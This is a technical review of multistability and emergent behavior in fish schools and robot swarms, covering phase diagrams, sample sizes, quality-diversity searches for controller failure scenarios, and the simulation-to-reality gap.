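In Couzin and colleagues' model of animal groups, each simulated fish avoids very close neighbors, aligns with those at a middle distance and moves toward those farther away. Tunstrøm and colleagues describe a range of settings in which the group can keep milling (circling a common center) or keep swimming in one direction. Fish that start in disorder tend to mill, while fish that start sufficiently aligned tend to stay aligned.

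Their golden shiners switched between the two patterns without any change in the tank. The team filmed three groups of the largest size and seven of every other size, each for 56 minutes.

| Fish in the group | Time polarized | Time milling | Switches per minute | Longest mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 3% | 2.0 | 17 s |
| 70 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 | 110 s |
| 150 | 18% | 36% | 1.2 | 708 s |
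| 300 | 5% | 45% | 0.8 | 1,245 s |

The differences between rows show the effect of a parameter, the number of fish. Crowding doesn't seem to explain why large groups mill more, because 30 fish in a tank a tenth of the size did not spend more time milling. The switches within each row happened at a fixed group size. Some began when a mill pressed against the wall. Others began in open water, when the leading fish of a polarized group turned, saw the tail and followed it, closing the group into a loop.

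On 4,119 occasions, a group left a recognizable pattern for more than a second. Only 47% of these disturbances ended in a different pattern. In the rest, the group returned to the one it had left.

Not every switch is evidence of multistability. The fish swam more slowly in their disordered state, so the individuals had changed their behavior along with the group. When they switched between milling and polarized motion, their speed, density and local alignment changed little or not at all, so Tunstrøm and colleagues consider those two patterns bistable. But nobody can inspect a fish's controller to confirm that it stayed the same.

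### A pattern that only seems stable

A 2026 study, *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish*, disputes that explanation for Couzin's model. The researchers simulated 100 fish and varied the radius within which each fish aligns with its neighbors. They ran 300 simulations from random starts at each radius. Every group milled at a radius of 2.8 body lengths or less, and every group became polarized at 3.4 or more. At 3.1, the runs split about evenly.

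They then gradually increased the radius and reduced it again, without restarting the fish. At the lowest noise level, groups that had switched from milling to polarized motion stayed polarized as the radius shrank. At an intermediate level, a group's history still strongly affected its pattern, but the group could switch in both directions. At the highest level, the mill never formed and the group's history had little effect.

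The researchers attribute this hysteresis to a noisy transcritical bifurcation, in which two patterns exchange stability at one setting. Only one pattern is stable on each side of that setting, although the other can linger. They support the explanation with a simple equation for polarization, P:

dP = rP(1 − P) dt + σ dW

Here r is the distance from the transition, dW is random noise, P = 0 stands for milling and P = 1 for polarized motion. Without noise, P settles at 0 when r is negative and at 1 when r is positive. The researchers chose this equation because it behaves much like the simulated fish, but they did not derive it from the rules the fish follow. It therefore shows that hysteresis is possible without two valleys, not that the fish model lacks them.

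A pattern that lingers past the end of the mission matters as much to an operator as a stable one. At a radius of 2, the group milled from the 300 random starts, but not when it arrived already polarized. The gradual sweep revealed this because it started each setting from the pattern left by the previous one. More random starts would probably not have revealed it.

### Ten rolling robots

In *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots*, Castro, Eloy and Ruffier (2024) reproduced several schooling patterns with ten robots, each 7 cm across. The robots had no cameras, so a computer used an overhead camera to reconstruct what each robot would see, calculated the robot's next move from that view alone and sent the command by Bluetooth. The main settings were the strengths of attraction and alignment, and the researchers ran each combination five times for 240 seconds.

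With weak alignment or strong attraction, the robots stayed together but moved in disorder. With strong alignment and moderate attraction, they milled. At some settings, such as an attraction of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.25, they alternated between milling and moving in one direction.

Castro and colleagues call this alternation bistable, but it may be a single repeating cycle rather than noise switching the swarm between two lasting patterns. To keep the robots in view, the team added a pull toward the center of the arena, so any group that moved off in one direction eventually had to turn back. As they point out, that pattern could therefore only be temporary.

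Switching between behaviors may also lead to more collisions. In one simulated example of each behavior, robots were in collision 21% of the time when the group alternated and 6% of the time when it milled. For the physical robots, the figures were 36% and 30%. One example of each is too few to establish a difference, but an operator would want to know about collisions during a transition as well as before and after it.

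### A ring or a rotating cluster

Ira Schwartz, Jason Hindes, Klementyna Szwaykowska and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory have studied swarms whose members react to old information. Each agent moves toward the positions that the others occupied a fixed time earlier, as it might if messages took time to arrive. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms*, use this equation for agent i:

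m r̈ᵢ = (α − β‖ṙᵢ‖²) ṙᵢ + (a/(N − 1)) Σ [rⱼ(t − τ) − rᵢ] + ξᵢ

The left side is mass times acceleration. The first term on the right pushes the agent toward a preferred speed, √(α/β). The second pulls it, with strength a, toward where the other agents were a time τ earlier. The last term, ξᵢ, is a small random force.

From typical starting conditions, the swarm settles into one of two patterns. In the ring, the agents spread out and circle a stationary center. In the rotating state, they collapse into a cluster that travels around a circle. The delay bends the cluster's path because each agent is pulled toward where the cluster used to be, which on a circular path lies partly toward the inside of the curve.

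The same parameter values can produce either pattern. With m, α, β and a all equal to 1 and a delay of 2.6, the equations give either a ring with a radius of 1 or a cluster that circles at a radius of about 0.83.

Hindes and colleagues calculated where each pattern is stable. On a chart of coupling strength against delay, the ring is stable below one curve and the rotating state above another, and both are stable in the region between the curves. To check the curves, they placed 600 simulated agents in each pattern, disturbed them slightly and tested whether the pattern had recovered after 20,000 time units. The results matched the calculation closely. But recovery from tiny disturbances does not show how large each basin is, so an operator cannot use the chart to predict how often a swarm will end up in each pattern.

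The overlap also implies hysteresis. If a congested radio network increases the delay past the upper curve, a ring collapses into a cluster. The cluster opens up again only when the delay falls below the lower curve. In the idealized model, all the agents in the cluster end up at the same point, so real robots would need a way to avoid collisions.

### Delay experiments with real vehicles

The robot experiments combine a few real vehicles with many simulated ones. *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (Szwaykowska, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which four wheeled robots and 46 virtual ones formed a ring with a delay of 2.5 seconds. The predicted radius was 0.6 m and the measured radius was 0.601 m. The experiment was a good test of the ring formula but not of multistability, because it produced only one pattern.

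In *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments*, Edwards, deZonia and colleagues (2020) changed the pattern of a swarm of one quadrotor and 49 simulated robots by increasing a delay. They started the swarm moving in a straight line and added 0.3 seconds to the delay every ten seconds. The swarm formed a ring at a delay of about 1.8 to 2.4 seconds and a rotating cluster at about 3.6 to 4.2 seconds. The real quadrotor could not keep up with the simulated cluster because safety features limited its speed. In a separate experiment, three small boats and 12 simulated ones also formed the patterns, even with collision avoidance.

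These changes came from changing a parameter. The evidence for multistability comes from three runs with similar starts, in which the swarm switched from the ring to the rotating cluster at delays of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.81 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute the differences to the starting arrangements and the way each run developed. But a swarm also takes time to leave a pattern that has become unstable, so some of the variation may come from how long each run spent at each delay. A cleaner test would fix the delay and start the same swarm once in each pattern, as Hindes and colleagues did in simulation.

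A motion-capture system located the vehicles and a computer added the delay, so the vehicles did not have to sense one another. The experiments therefore support the theory of how such swarms move, but are weaker evidence about swarms that rely on their own sensors and radios.

### Macrostates and phase diagrams

Analytical Swarm Chemistry, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, examines which parameter values reliably produce a behavior under a fixed control rule. Vega and colleagues vary the number of robots (N), their speed (v), their turning rate (ω), and the range (γ) and opening angle (φ) of their field of view. They define a behavior as a macrostate, a set of swarm arrangements whose measurements fall within chosen limits.

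Their milling rule is the one-bit steering rule that can produce cyclic pursuit, with every robot driving forward at speed v. To decide whether the swarm is milling, they use a measure called circliness:

c = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

Here d_max and d_min are the distances from the center of mass to the farthest and nearest robots. The swarm counts as milling if c is below 0.01 and the robots' average speed equals v. Under the limit on c, if the nearest robot is 1 m from the center, the farthest can be almost 1.01 m away. The speed condition excludes a ring of stationary robots.

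For diffusion, the robots reverse when they detect another robot and otherwise turn on the spot. The swarm counts as diffused if the variance of nearest-neighbor distances is below 0.005, which means the robots are evenly spaced.

Vega and colleagues chose the limits by eye, and the choice affects the results. A forerunner to this work, *Indirect Swarm Control* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2023), counted anything with c below 0.3 as a mill. That limit allows the farthest robot to be almost 30% farther from the center than the nearest, so applying it to the same simulations would give a larger milling region.

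A phase diagram shows the results for two parameters at a time. The team simulated each combination of values ten times and colored it by how often the behavior occurred. A change of color along an axis shows the effect of that axis's parameter. A pale color means that the behavior occurred in six or seven of the ten runs, so the outcome varied even though the parameters were identical.

Milling occurred only in a narrow band on the diagram of N against φ, so changing the number of robots can end it unless the field of view changes too. Diffusion also depended on N and φ, but it occurred at every speed and turning rate on the diagrams.

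Phase diagrams can omit behaviors that arise only from very specific starting arrangements. In 2023, Vega and colleagues identified six behaviors under the milling rule: a stable mill, a pulsing mill, an ellipse, disorganized motion, a circle that repeatedly collapses and re-forms, and separate groups. Their phase diagrams omitted the pulsing mill and the collapsing circle for this reason. The simulations behind the diagrams required only that the robots start close enough together to form a connected group.

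### When a mill is certain to last

The 2023 paper also gives conditions under which a perfect mill can continue indefinitely:

φ = 2π/N and v/ω ≤ γ / (2 sin(π/N))

The robots then sit at the corners of a regular polygon, each with the next robot at the limit of its viewing angle and range. The radius of the mill is γ / (2 sin(π/N)). Six robots with a 60-degree view and a range of 1 m would form a mill with a radius of 1 m, provided each robot's turning circle was no larger.

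These conditions are sufficient for an undisturbed mill to last, but not for one to form. Simulated robots that met the conditions often formed a perfect mill from general starting states, but a few swarms near the limit on turning radius eventually fell apart. Mills also form when the conditions are not met, so the formula covers only part of the region where milling is possible.

For the physical test in the later paper, Vega and colleagues used small robots whose cameras detected green balls mounted on the other robots. Six robots with a 50-degree view formed a mill, as the phase diagram predicted. Seven should also have worked, but their mill gradually broke apart. Seven robots come closest to the exact condition, which calls for a view of about 51.4 degrees, so being close to that condition did not make the mill robust. Diffusion was more reliable, appearing in every trial with eight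 robots.

An earlier test used groups of 4 to 11 robots, each with a 12-degree field of view. Well-shaped mills appeared with nine or more robots, as the simulated diagram predicted. The diagram also predicts that the mill will break into smaller groups with more than about 31 robots, but the team had too few robots to test this.

### Planned transitions

Some swarms are supposed to change behavior during a task. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, model such changes by tracking the density of robots in each phase of a task, such as searching or returning home. For phase s, the density ρₛ changes according to

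∂ρₛ/∂t = −∇·(uₛρₛ) + ∇·(Dₛ∇ρₛ) + Rₛ

The first term on the right moves robots in a chosen direction, the second spreads them out, and Rₛ transfers robots between phases. A neural network uses each robot's observations to set the strengths of these three processes. The team tested the method on foraging, formation changes, and search and rescue, in simulation and with small wheeled robots.

A robot that switches phase starts to follow different instructions, so this is not multistability. The designers list the phases in advance, so the model can help control expected transitions but can't reveal a pattern that nobody included. Chance can still affect the timing. If robots switch at a rate of 0.02 per second while a trigger is active, the average wait is 50 seconds, but about 14% of them will wait more than 100 seconds.

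### How many runs a map needs

Suppose a controller disperses the swarm from 10% of starts and makes it mill from the rest. The chance that n independent runs all miss dispersal is 0.9ⁿ. For five runs, that is 59%. Ten runs, the number behind each point on Vega and colleagues' phase diagrams, would miss it 35% of the time. In general, if a behavior occurs with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

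n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of starts that lead to the behavior | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, if a swarm mills in ten runs out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Similar results at neighboring settings make such a high rate less likely, but only if the behavior changes smoothly from one setting to the next.

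The runs must also sample the starting conditions that will occur in use. Twenty-nine simulations with robots scattered at random are weak evidence of how robots will behave when they roll out of a truck in a line. An analyst can also add a few runs that start the swarm in each known pattern and check whether it stays there.

If noise causes the switch, the length of the runs matters as much as their number. Suppose a swarm leaves its pattern once every 1,000 seconds on average, with an equal chance of leaving at every moment. A 100-second run would miss the switch about 90% of the time. Thirty such runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it, and so would one run of 3,000 seconds. But if the starting state alone decides the outcome, extending a single run reveals nothing about the other basins.

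### Quality-diversity search with uncertain results

In its basic form, MAP-Elites runs each controller once, so a lucky run can put a poor controller in the archive and keep it there, because later controllers must beat that lucky score to replace it. Suppose the stored controller in a cell has a fitness of 0.8, and weaker challengers usually score 0.6 but exceed 0.8 in 1% of their runs. After 300 such challengers, there is a 95% chance that at least one has replaced the stored controller.

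Luck can also put a controller in the wrong cell. The controller that mills from 90% of starts has a 10% chance of entering the map under dispersal. If that cell is empty, the controller stays there until a fitter one replaces it. An operator who picks it to spread the robots out will get milling instead nine times out of ten.

The simplest remedy is to run every controller several times and average the results. This takes many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a fifth takes 25 runs. Engebraaten and colleagues tried 40,000 controllers in each search, so running each one 29 times would take 1.16 million runs per search.

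Adaptive sampling saves runs by retesting only the controllers that look good enough to enter the archive. If a tenth of the 40,000 passed after one run, 28 more runs for each of them would bring the total to 152,000. However, a good controller is discarded if its first run is unlucky. The search can also keep retesting stored controllers and move them when their average descriptor falls in another cell. This makes the map more accurate but can lower its coverage, because some cells were filled only by luck.

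Another approach stores several controllers in each cell, so that a controller with one lucky score does not displace all the others. Closely related controllers tend to behave alike, so their combined scores can roughly substitute for repeated tests. This takes more memory rather than more runs during the search, but an operator still has to test the candidates in a cell before choosing one.

Averaging over runs works for small random errors but can file a multistable controller under a behavior that none of its runs showed. Filing the controller under its most common behavior avoids this but omits the rarer ones. A map for safety analysis should instead keep the count for each behavior, such as 26 mills and 3 dispersals in 29 runs, so that an analyst can find every controller that produced even one dispersal.

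The analyst can also score controllers by their worst run instead of their average. Each controller then needs the same number of runs, because an extra run can raise its worst harm score but never lower it.

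## Searching for test environments instead of controllers

Some researchers look for the conditions under which a controller does worst by keeping it fixed and mutating the map, the obstacles, the faults, the starting positions or the behavior of other agents. Wei and colleagues evolved obstacle layouts for a flock in this way, but their score rewarded only poor performance, not variety. Quality-diversity search instead produces a chart of different failures.

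### What changes when the controller is fixed

MAP-Elites works as before, but its parts take on different roles:

| Part of the search | Repertoire of controllers | Chart of failures |
|---|---|---|
| What the search mutates | The controller | The scenario |
| What stays fixed | Usually the environment | The controller |
| Score | Performance | Loss of performance |
| Descriptor | Features of the group's behavior | Features of the scenario or the run |
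| What each cell keeps | The best controller found | The worst scenario found |

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, defines the goal as maximizing the QD-score, which here is the sum of the performance losses in all filled cells.

Suppose an engineer tests a flocking program and describes each scenario by its number of obstacles and its number of faulty robots. The score is the time the flock spends broken up. The finished grid might show 55 seconds for five obstacles and one faulty robot, but only 10 seconds for five obstacles and no faults. The engineer can read across the cells for five obstacles to see how many faulty robots the flock tolerates.

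### The robot arm that stopped at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied this idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm guesses which of several bottles the person wants and helps them reach it. They argued that the worst scenario is rarely worth finding because it tends to be obvious and unlikely, such as a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. A designer would rather know how noisy the user's input can get before the arm fails.

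With two bottles, each scenario consisted of nine numbers: two coordinates per bottle and five sideways errors of up to 5 cm in the simulated user's path. The score was the time to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. The descriptor combined the distance between the bottles with a measure of the user's errors, either their overall size or how rational the user's actions appeared. The table shows the share of cells that each method filled after 10,000 scenarios, averaged over five trials. One of the methods, CMA-ES, is a standard optimizer that searches for a single worst case.

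| Descriptor | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and size of errors, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and size of errors, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random sampling does poorly because evenly spread scenarios do not have evenly spread descriptors. For example, all five errors stay within 1 cm in only one random scenario out of 3,125, so 10,000 samples contain about three nearly perfect users. MAP-Elites finds such users by making small changes to the most accurate ones it has already found.

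Many of the failures were predictable, since noisy input can mislead the arm when two bottles are close together. But the arm also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood directly behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, it stopped at the near one and stayed there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the program's cost function, which drops near any bottle and so makes the program overestimate the chance that the user wants the closest one. The simulated user also pushed more gently near each point on the planned path, too gently to overcome the arm's own motion. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have had to work against the robot's motion.

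The descriptor did not measure whether the bottles were in line, but the search still found the failure because the slowest scenario in each cell scored highest. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding such a feature to the descriptor once a failure has revealed it, then searching again.

### When each test takes minutes

Simulating 10,000 scenarios is practical if each takes seconds. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them. Each simulation took about two minutes, so 10,000 runs would occupy one processor for about two weeks.

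They therefore trained a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict the outcome of a scenario. The search first looks for varied failures among the network's predictions, which takes little time. The simulator then tests the most promising scenarios, and the results are added to the archive and the network's training data. Early predictions are often wrong, but the search selects scenarios that the network wrongly predicts will fail, and training on their simulation results corrects the network.

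After 10,000 simulated scenarios, the surrogate methods had significantly higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites in two of three experiments and no significant advantage in the third. In the joystick task, they found failures when the user was nearly perfect and the bottles were widely spaced. MAP-Elites found none under those conditions, so an engineer with only the MAP-Elites chart could have mistaken that region for a safe one.

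Time limits create a further difficulty, because all scenarios that reach the limit have the same score. Once a cell holds one, no other can improve on it, and a search that follows improvements loses its direction. CMA-MAE, a descendant of MAP-Elites that Bhatt and colleagues also used, gives each cell a threshold that rises gradually:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × score

With α = 0.5, a starting threshold of 0 and repeated scores of 10, the improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The search stays in a promising region for a while and then moves toward cells it has visited less.

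### Maps that defeat path planners

*QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) used CMA-MAE to test programs that plan collision-free paths for many agents on a grid, as in a robotic warehouse. Researchers usually compare such programs on 33 standard maps, and programs can be overfitted to them.

QD-MAPPER generates new maps by varying the weights of a small neural network that grows a layout from a fixed seed. A solver then makes the fewest changes needed to connect all open tiles and have obstacles cover 30% to 70% of the map. The descriptor combines the number of obstacles with how closely the map's 3 × 3 tile patterns resemble those of mazes. For each program, the team tested 10,000 maps of 32 × 32 tiles, with five sets of start and goal positions per map.

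LaCAM3, a planner reported to solve 99% of the standard benchmark, ran out of time on maps with long corridors and entrances one tile wide. PBS, which searches for a good priority order for the agents, sometimes stopped without a solution well before its 20-second limit. This problem had not shown up on the standard maps.

QD-MAPPER can also look for maps on which two programs perform differently, scoring each map by the difference in their runtime or success rate. Qian and colleagues first compared PBS with EECBS, a planner that resolves collisions one at a time. They then compared PIBT, which moves agents step by step according to a fixed rule, with Learn to Follow, in which all agents share a trained policy. They retested four example maps from each comparison with 200 new sets of positions. The success rates below are the share of problems solved for the first pair and the share of agents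 that reached their goals for the second.

| Programs compared | Map A | Map B | Map C | Map D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EECBS / PBS | 95.5% / 69.5% | 56.5% / 96.5% | 14.5% / 43.0% | 100% / 77.5% |
| PIBT / Learn to Follow | 70% / 56% | 80% / 96% | 52% / 80% | 96% / 96% |

The two rows show different sets of four maps. On map B of the first row, EECBS took an average of 9.8 seconds and PBS took 2.0 seconds. An earlier comparison had favored EECBS on five of six standard maps. Qian and colleagues found that the two performed similarly on most generated maps and that each had strengths.

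The search judged each map on only five problems, so some maps probably entered the archive through luck. The large gaps in the table remained in retests on 200 problems, but Qian and colleagues did not retest the whole archive. The comparison may be unfair to Learn to Follow, which was designed for agents that keep receiving new goals. In these tests, agents stopped at their first goal, where they could block others.

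### Weak spots of a trained football team

A team can score low without making a mistake, because some situations are hopeless for any team. MADRID, the method that Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, therefore searches for varied situations in which a team has high regret. Regret is the gap between what the team achieves and what a better one would have achieved.

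They tested TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Each of its ten outfield players chooses its own actions, while the game controls the goalkeeper. A scenario consists of the positions of 20 players and the ball, 42 numbers in all. Since nobody has a perfect team for comparison, MADRID uses 51 reference teams: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game. It estimates regret as

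regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. Suppose a reference team scores from a given position. Regret is 1 if neither side scores from there when TiZero plays itself, and 2 if the first TiZero team concedes. MADRID averages four repetitions because the same start can lead to different outcomes.

The grid has a layer for each reference team, and each layer has 160 cells for the position of the ball, which makes 8,160 cells in total. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. The reference teams scored about 70% of the time, although each test lasted only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

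The failures were also varied. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal when under no pressure, and failed to tackle opponents who walked with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles when a teammate was better placed.

TiZero was still better on average than the weaker teams on random positions, where average regret was slightly below zero. A version of MADRID that kept the archive but drew every new position at random did worse than the full method, which is evidence that mutating earlier failures helps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes MADRID, reports the same two baselines, neither of which is a rival method from the testing literature.

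### Whether variety costs faults

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compared quality-diversity search with MDPFuzz, a leading test method that mutates starting situations and keeps those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. The tested programs landed a spacecraft, controlled a two-legged walker and drove a taxi on a grid. The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing, with 5,000 tests per task.

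| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

The evidence that these methods find a wider variety of faults was weaker. For the lander, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of faulty behavior than random testing, and novelty search found 138% more. No method differed significantly from random testing on the other two tasks.

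The answer also depended on how the team measured variety. When they compared final positions instead, the lander's failures under quality-diversity search were up to 30% less spread out than under random testing, probably because the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same ridge. For the taxi, MDPFuzz had the most varied final states. The choice of descriptor also affected novelty search. On the walker, it found almost twice as many faults as random testing with one pair of features and about 20% fewer with another.

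MDPFuzz may have been an easy baseline to beat. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found that steering MDPFuzz toward unfamiliar states did not help it find more faults, and that a version without this steering usually did better.

In 2026, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues followed with a larger study, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They again used three tasks and two quality-diversity methods, but added tests whose outcome varies by chance. They concluded that quality diversity increases the variety of faults without significantly reducing the number found, a more modest claim about the number of faults than the 2024 results suggested. They also used the variation between repeated runs to build a descriptor that needs no knowledge of the task, which could help with swarms whose important features nobody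 knows yet.

An archive of failures becomes less useful when the policy under test changes. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) observe that most methods of this kind produce tests tailored to one policy. After a software update, an engineer can rerun the old tests to see whether the failures are fixed, but needs a new search to find any failures that the update introduced.

### Rare, extreme events in military simulations

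Military analysts also search fixed simulations for unexpected outcomes. *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) presents a method called LANTERN and defines emergent behavior as rare, extreme events. An event is extreme if some measured outcome is unusually high or low. It is rare if few input settings can produce it, or if it seldom occurs even at those that can.

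A rare, extreme event is different from a group pattern. A ring that a swarm forms in every run is emergent in the usual robotics sense, but it is not rare and may not affect any outcome that the analyst measures. A single missile that misses by an unusual distance would count for LANTERN even if the group formed no pattern. The article calls rare, extreme events practical but inconclusive signs of important interactions.

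LANTERN relies mainly on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to predict the outcome at every untested setting and how uncertain each prediction is. The method next tests a setting where the predicted outcome is extreme, the uncertainty is high, or both. Analysts begin with a broad sample, look for ordinary peaks, and then use specialized searches for narrow peaks and for settings where the outcome varies widely by chance. After each round, they decide what to examine next.

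Georgia Tech's (2023) announcement of the thesis behind the method describes two demonstrations. In one, aircraft fly through air defenses, and the search varies where they turn. A standard Bayesian search tested 130 turning points, with 80 runs each, but converged on one peak in survival and missed others. Another version divides up the range and penalizes peaks it has already found. It located peaks in survival with about 3% of the effort of random sampling.

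The other demonstration is a four-against-four air battle that varies one side's missile-firing distance. A search aimed at high variability found 140% more rare, chance-driven extremes than random sampling did with the same budget. Both demonstrations varied only one input, so they are weak evidence about searches over dozens of robot positions.

### Impossible scenarios and misleading frequencies

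A search that rewards failure will exploit anything the simulator allows, including situations irrelevant to real use. It may place a package beyond the arm's reach or start two robots in the same spot. Bhatt and colleagues found that some of their early failures occurred because the simulated arm could not reach places that the real arm could. Finding such simulator errors is useful, but they are not faults in the controller.

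One remedy is to repair invalid scenarios. Like Qian and colleagues, Bhatt and colleagues used a solver that makes the smallest change needed for a scenario to be valid. They also subtracted the size of the repair from the score, because otherwise the search drifted toward scenarios with objects outside the workspace, which the solver then had to move back to the edge.

A valid scenario can still be unrealistic. Nikolaidis describes training a generative model on human-designed environments, then searching only among the environments the model can produce. This gave natural-looking levels for video games. For safety testing, the drawback is that the model may be unable to produce an unusual but real environment that was missing from its training examples.

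Surrogate models help indirectly by making detailed, slow simulators practical to use. They do not make a crude simulator more accurate, because the network learns to predict whatever that simulator produces.

The most direct reply is to reproduce a failure physically. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recreated some of their failures on a real robot arm controlled with a joystick. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. These tests show that the failures can happen if people act that way, but not how often people do. Bhatt and colleagues explain that measuring this would take a very large number of participants because the failures are rare.

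The archive cannot provide that frequency either. Suppose one kind of situation arises in one mission out of 200, and 2% of its variations make a swarm fail, so it causes a failure in one mission out of 10,000. Another kind arises in every mission and causes failure half the time. The archive gives each kind one cell and marks both cells as failures. To estimate risk, an analyst needs separate data on how often each situation occurs and a fair sample of runs within it.

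### How little of this work concerns swarms

Most of these systems are not swarms, meaning many robots that each act on local information. The arm studies involve one robot and one person, and the programs that Mazouni and colleagues tested each control a single agent. Most of the planners in *QD-MAPPER* compute all agents' paths together. Learn to Follow comes closer, with up to 150 agents that use a local view to avoid one another, although each starts with a route planned on the map. TiZero's players act separately, but each receives information about players on both teams. Wei and colleagues tested a swarm algorithm but did not use a quality-diversity archive. *QED* varied a swarm's environment to build a repertoire of controllers rather than to find faults in a single controller.

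The method would still suit computation-free robots. An analyst could fix the four wheel speeds of the 2014 gathering controller and search over starting arrangements, using the final spread of the robots as the score. The smallest ring with a robot in the middle that Steinberg and Solovey simulated has seven robots. Describing a starting arrangement of seven robots takes 21 numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each, which is half as many as in a MADRID scenario. Testing 10,000 arrangements 29 times each, to allow for sensor and wheel noise, would take 290,000 runs. Gauci and colleagues used more than 60 times as many to find the controller.

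## Whether discovered behaviors occur on real robots

Almost every search described so far ran in a simulator. The difference between what happens in simulation and on physical robots is called the reality gap. Because of it, some of the behaviors found may be products of simulator errors, and the searches may have missed behaviors that only real friction, delays or sensor faults produce. The 2025 review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes the gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator doesn't reproduce accurately.

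### False discoveries and missing behaviors

Neural networks optimized in simulation are typically less effective on real swarms than the simulation predicts (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021), a problem known as the reality gap. When the search is for new behaviors rather than for solutions to a known task, a simulator error can also look like a discovery. Suppose 1% of controllers produce a pattern that works only because simulated robots slide past each other without friction. A random sample of 5,000 controllers would contain about 50 of them. Novelty search would probably try more such controllers if the pattern looked unusual.

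Behaviors missing from the simulator are harder to notice, because nothing in the simulation indicates that they exist. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, a controller trained to spread robots out produced something like gathering on real TurtleBots. The simulator also lacked the real robots' hardware protection layer, which made the robots slow down, turn away or stop farther apart.

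A fault can also lead to a new behavior. While testing a rotating ring of robots for *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, the researchers saw one faulty robot repeatedly miss the robot ahead, drift inward and break up the ring. This prompted them to give one robot a different rule that made it spin in place when it saw nothing. That robot moved to the center and the others circled it, a pattern they called a bull's-eye. They doubt they would have found it without the physical runs.

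Sometimes a behavior keeps its pattern but its timing changes. Imran and colleagues ran the same code for Fireworks, a behavior in which the group repeatedly contracts and expands, on large ground robots and on drones. One cycle took about 158 control steps on both. But the ground robots ran 21 steps per second and the drones ran 5.9, so a cycle lasted 7.6 seconds on the ground robots and 26.9 seconds on the drones.

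### Making the simulated robots worse

Ricardo Vega, Cameron Nowzari and colleagues proposed a way to narrow these problems without building a highly detailed simulator. Their process, which they call Reality-to-Simulation-to-Reality for Swarms (RSRS), appeared in *Simulate Less, Expect More* and has four steps:

1. Measure how the real robots move and sense.
2. Build a simple simulator in which the robots are no more capable than the real ones, with exaggerated errors.
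3. Explore that simulator for behaviors and the conditions that produce them.
4. Try the most promising conditions on the real robots.

If the results disagree, the engineer repairs whichever is cheaper to change, the robot or the simulator, and repeats the process. The hope behind step 2 is that

B_r(E) ≥ B_s(E)

where B_s(E) is the probability that a behavior forms in simulation under conditions E, and B_r(E) is the probability that it forms on the real robots. If this holds, anything that nearly always works in the harsher simulation will nearly always work in reality.

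The process requires enough simulated noise to cover every path a real robot could take, but this does not guarantee that a group pattern forms as often in simulation as on real robots. Noise can help a pattern form. The researchers attribute the bull's-eye partly to errors in sensing and movement, so a simulator that exaggerates those errors might make the pattern seem more common than it is on real robots.

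The first successful test used nine two-wheeled robots called Flockbots. When commanded to drive at 25 mm per second, three of them averaged between 21.5 and 22.3 mm per second. Their sensors falsely detected a robot 5–8% of the time and updated only about every 130 milliseconds. The simulated robots had a wider spread of speed errors and a simpler, less capable sensor. A speed of 0.15 m per second and a turning rate of 0.75 radians per second worked best in simulation, and the nine real robots formed a rotating ring in the first trial with those settings.

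Five of nine physical experiments matched the simulator's phase diagram. In the other four, the real robots formed a ring more easily than the simulated ones. *Simulate Less, Expect More* counts those four as support for the inequality, while *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* reports that only five of the same nine experiments matched.

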